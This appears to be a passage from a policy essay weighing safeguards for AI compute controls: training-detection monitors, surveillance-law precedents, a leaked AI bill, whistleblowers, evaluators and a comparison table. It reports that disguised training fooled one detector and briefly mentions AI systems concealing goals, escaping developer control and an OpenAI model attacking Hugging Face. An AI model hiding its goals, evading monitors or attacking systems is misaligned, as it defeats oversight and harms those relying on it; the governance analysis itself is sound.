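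Petrie and colleagues describe another approach, "compute accounting", in which an owner proves that a site ran no unpermitted jobs. Their devices would issue a receipt for each permitted job, and the receipts would have to add up to everything the site could have computed. The total would need to be very exact, because a site with 130,000 H100s performs about 10²⁶ FLOP a month at 30% utilisation, and a 1% gap in its receipts could hide a run as large as the treaty's limit.

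The essayist who warned of draconian measures once shared Shavit's hope but gave it up because they saw no meaningful precedent in computing for a mechanism that was both private and selective. Two prototypes from 2026 suggest this view is too pessimistic about privacy, though perhaps not about selectivity.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide every second, such as temperature, power and memory use. Without seeing any weights or data, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models. Accuracy fell when they disguised the training, to 43% in the hardest case. A chip's owner could also falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it.

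An outside sensor avoids that last problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply cables of an Nvidia H200. From five seconds of current readings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28% to 69%, so a developer who evaded detection would still train more slowly. But they tested only one chip, and an inspector would need access to the building and would probably have to leave equipment there.

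These monitors may register both a model for cancer research and a reckless attempt at superintelligence simply as training, so the essay's pessimism still holds for any rule about purpose or danger. Enforcing a rule about size requires less information, because an inspector mainly has to establish that thousands of chips in one place were training for weeks. The inspector could combine many readings to reduce errors, but that won't help if some ordinary job causes the detector to misread every chip at once.

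A probe can also be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models, and even users' text. So the inspector's equipment would need its own information barrier. It could also record less data. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 measurements, the detector lost little accuracy. This looks like a risk-superior move, though a spy might still learn something from the remaining measurements.

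### Courts, reports and expiry dates

American surveillance law has relied on most of the legal safeguards that people propose for compute, so its record is a useful test.

A special court approves surveillance for foreign intelligence, usually after hearing only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, but that figure understates its scrutiny, because officials rewrote some applications after judges questioned them. Over three months in 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially in this way. The stronger evidence against the court is that from 2006 it repeatedly approved the bulk collection of telephone records. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court, which had heard both sides, ruled that the law didn't allow this. A court that reviews compute orders should therefore hear from the owner of the chips, or from an independent lawyer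 if the evidence is secret.

Published reports have done some good, but usually after the harm was done. In 2023 the government released a court opinion showing that the FBI had misused a database of intercepted messages more than 278,000 times. By then the FBI had tightened its rules, and its yearly searches for information on Americans had fallen from almost 3 million to about 120,000. Much of the earlier figure came from one investigation of a cyberattack, so the improvement was smaller than it seems.

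That database came from Section 702, a 2008 law on collecting foreigners' communications. The law has always had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 the House rejected renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress extended the law only to the end of the month (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that would toughen penalties for abuse and require the FBI to justify some searches in writing (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). A day later Congress instead moved the expiry date to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). By then, another attempt at a temporary extension had failed, with opposition from both parties (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program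 is set to expire*, 2026).

Expiry dates gave critics some leverage. In *Keep Pushing*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2026) describes legislators from both parties using Section 702's April deadline to hold out for a warrant requirement. But Section 702 had by then lasted 18 years. If a law comes up for renewal every five years and has a 90% chance each time, it will last 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 years on average. Surveillance may also continue for a time after a lapse, because the court's existing approvals last up to a year and can outlive the statute. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) notes a debate over what a lapse would mean.

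An expiry date on a compute control exchanges one risk for another, because deadlock could let the control lapse. Little would happen for a few months if a reporting duty lapsed, but if a training cap did, developers could start using years of accumulated improvements the next day.

### A judge's permission to block a model

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and no other agency could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

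This would stop Commerce from repeating what it did in June, when it put Fable 5 out of use for 18 days with a letter that gave no details. It would also answer the worry that a new law merely adds to officials' existing powers, provided the courts read the ban on other suspensions as covering export controls.

The safeguards greatly reduce protection. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that judges would decide "without deference" to Commerce and would have to consider the harm of a ban to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for misalignment, because a system that conceals its goals may give no clear warning before it acts. Anthropic has promised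 to rewrite a different part of the draft, which deals with state laws.

Surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise a wiretap immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let officials stop a model or a training run at once and require them to justify the order within a week. Officials could still hurt a company by issuing the order in a week that is bad for it, so the law would also have to forbid repeated orders on the same evidence. This rule would give up far less protection than the leaked draft and still rule out an unexplained 18-day ban.

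### People who can raise the alarm

Whistleblower protection is close to risk-superior, since the same law can help whistleblowers expose both reckless developers and abusive officials. Its drawbacks are mostly frivolous lawsuits and some lost trade secrets. Winter and Bullock find current American rules too narrow. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to deal with such risks. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who tell the authorities about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

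Those rules are about dangerous companies. If officials misused a chip register or an off-switch, the people most likely to know would be other officials and their contractors. A compute law would have to protect them as well if they reported it, even when the evidence is classified. Leicht similarly wants protection for people whose work involves both AI developers and the defence establishment.

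He would also divide authority so that intelligence agencies don't become the only ones that understand the most powerful models. He argues that once information is classified, those agencies can keep saying nobody else is qualified to judge. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to set limits, and outside evaluators to test models. The investigators could be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but doesn't regulate airlines. AI already has a small precedent for outside investigation. After an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, two outside research groups, Redwood Research and METR, got the task of evaluating what had gone wrong.

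Outside evaluators add protection only if they are strict. Under the leaked bill, they could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they check. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan House bill, would set requirements for evaluators. That should make audits better, but an evaluator that needs a government licence is less able to contradict the government.

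### Building skill before using force

Winter and Bullock want governments to learn how to regulate AI before they restrict it. They call for reporting duties, audits, government testing of models, much better pay for technical staff and secure ways to share information. The burden on companies would be light. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

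The case for preparing early is that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that begins when the danger is obvious will probably act late and clumsily. Early preparation therefore prevents one cause of harsh controls, laws passed in panic after a disaster. It also allows "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model showing dangerous abilities in a test.

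They answer the objection that officials who are given new tools will look for reasons to use them. They reply that skill at testing models is much harder to turn against citizens than a power to ban models, and that elected politicians should supervise both. They leave out broader emergency powers because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how a government could use such powers to punish a company. This reply is convincing for testing and hiring, but less so for large stores of data, which an abusive government could use without passing another law.

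Whether preparation is risk-superior depends on what it is compared with. It adds some protection and very little danger compared with having no new law. But it offers much less protection than an immediate cap if a catastrophic system is built before the government is ready, because nothing in the programme slows training.

### When the government ignores the law

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the notice and reasons the law requires. A judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Leicht concedes that none of his proposals is "government-proof" in the worst case. He thinks most officials are reluctant regulators rather than would-be tyrants, which is probably true but does little to reduce the risk from the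 exceptions.

Winter and Bullock suggest a law under which officials could use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would address the danger of automated soldiers and police that obey one leader, but only if the leader did not order a version without the refusals.

| Safeguard | Protection against misalignment given up | Risk-superior? | If the government ignores the law |
|---|---|---|---|
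| Excluding consumer hardware | Little now, more each year | Nearly, for now | Holds for years if the chips contain no control mechanism |
| Monitors that report only a verdict | Little, unless a developer can fool them | Yes, if they prove reliable | Holds if the device cannot record anything more |
| Court approval | Speed, and dangers that are hard to prove | No | Fails |
| Expiry dates | All of it, if renewal fails | No | Fails |
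| Published reports and inspectors | Very little | Yes | Mostly fails, though earlier reports stay public |
| Whistleblower protection | Very little | Yes | Fails, though some people may speak anyway |
| Divided authority | Some speed | Only if the evaluators are strict | Weakens, but outsiders can still raise the alarm |
| Capacity before restriction | None compared with no law, possibly a lot compared with a cap | Depends on the baseline | Officials could misuse the data |
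| Multi-party control | Depends on how many keyholders must agree | It can be | Holds if the other keyholders are beyond that government's reach |

The most reliable safeguards limit what a government can physically do. Even these cannot stop soldiers from seizing a data centre, which takes no special hardware. Legislators also have to choose these safeguards before manufacturers build the chips and officials collect the data.
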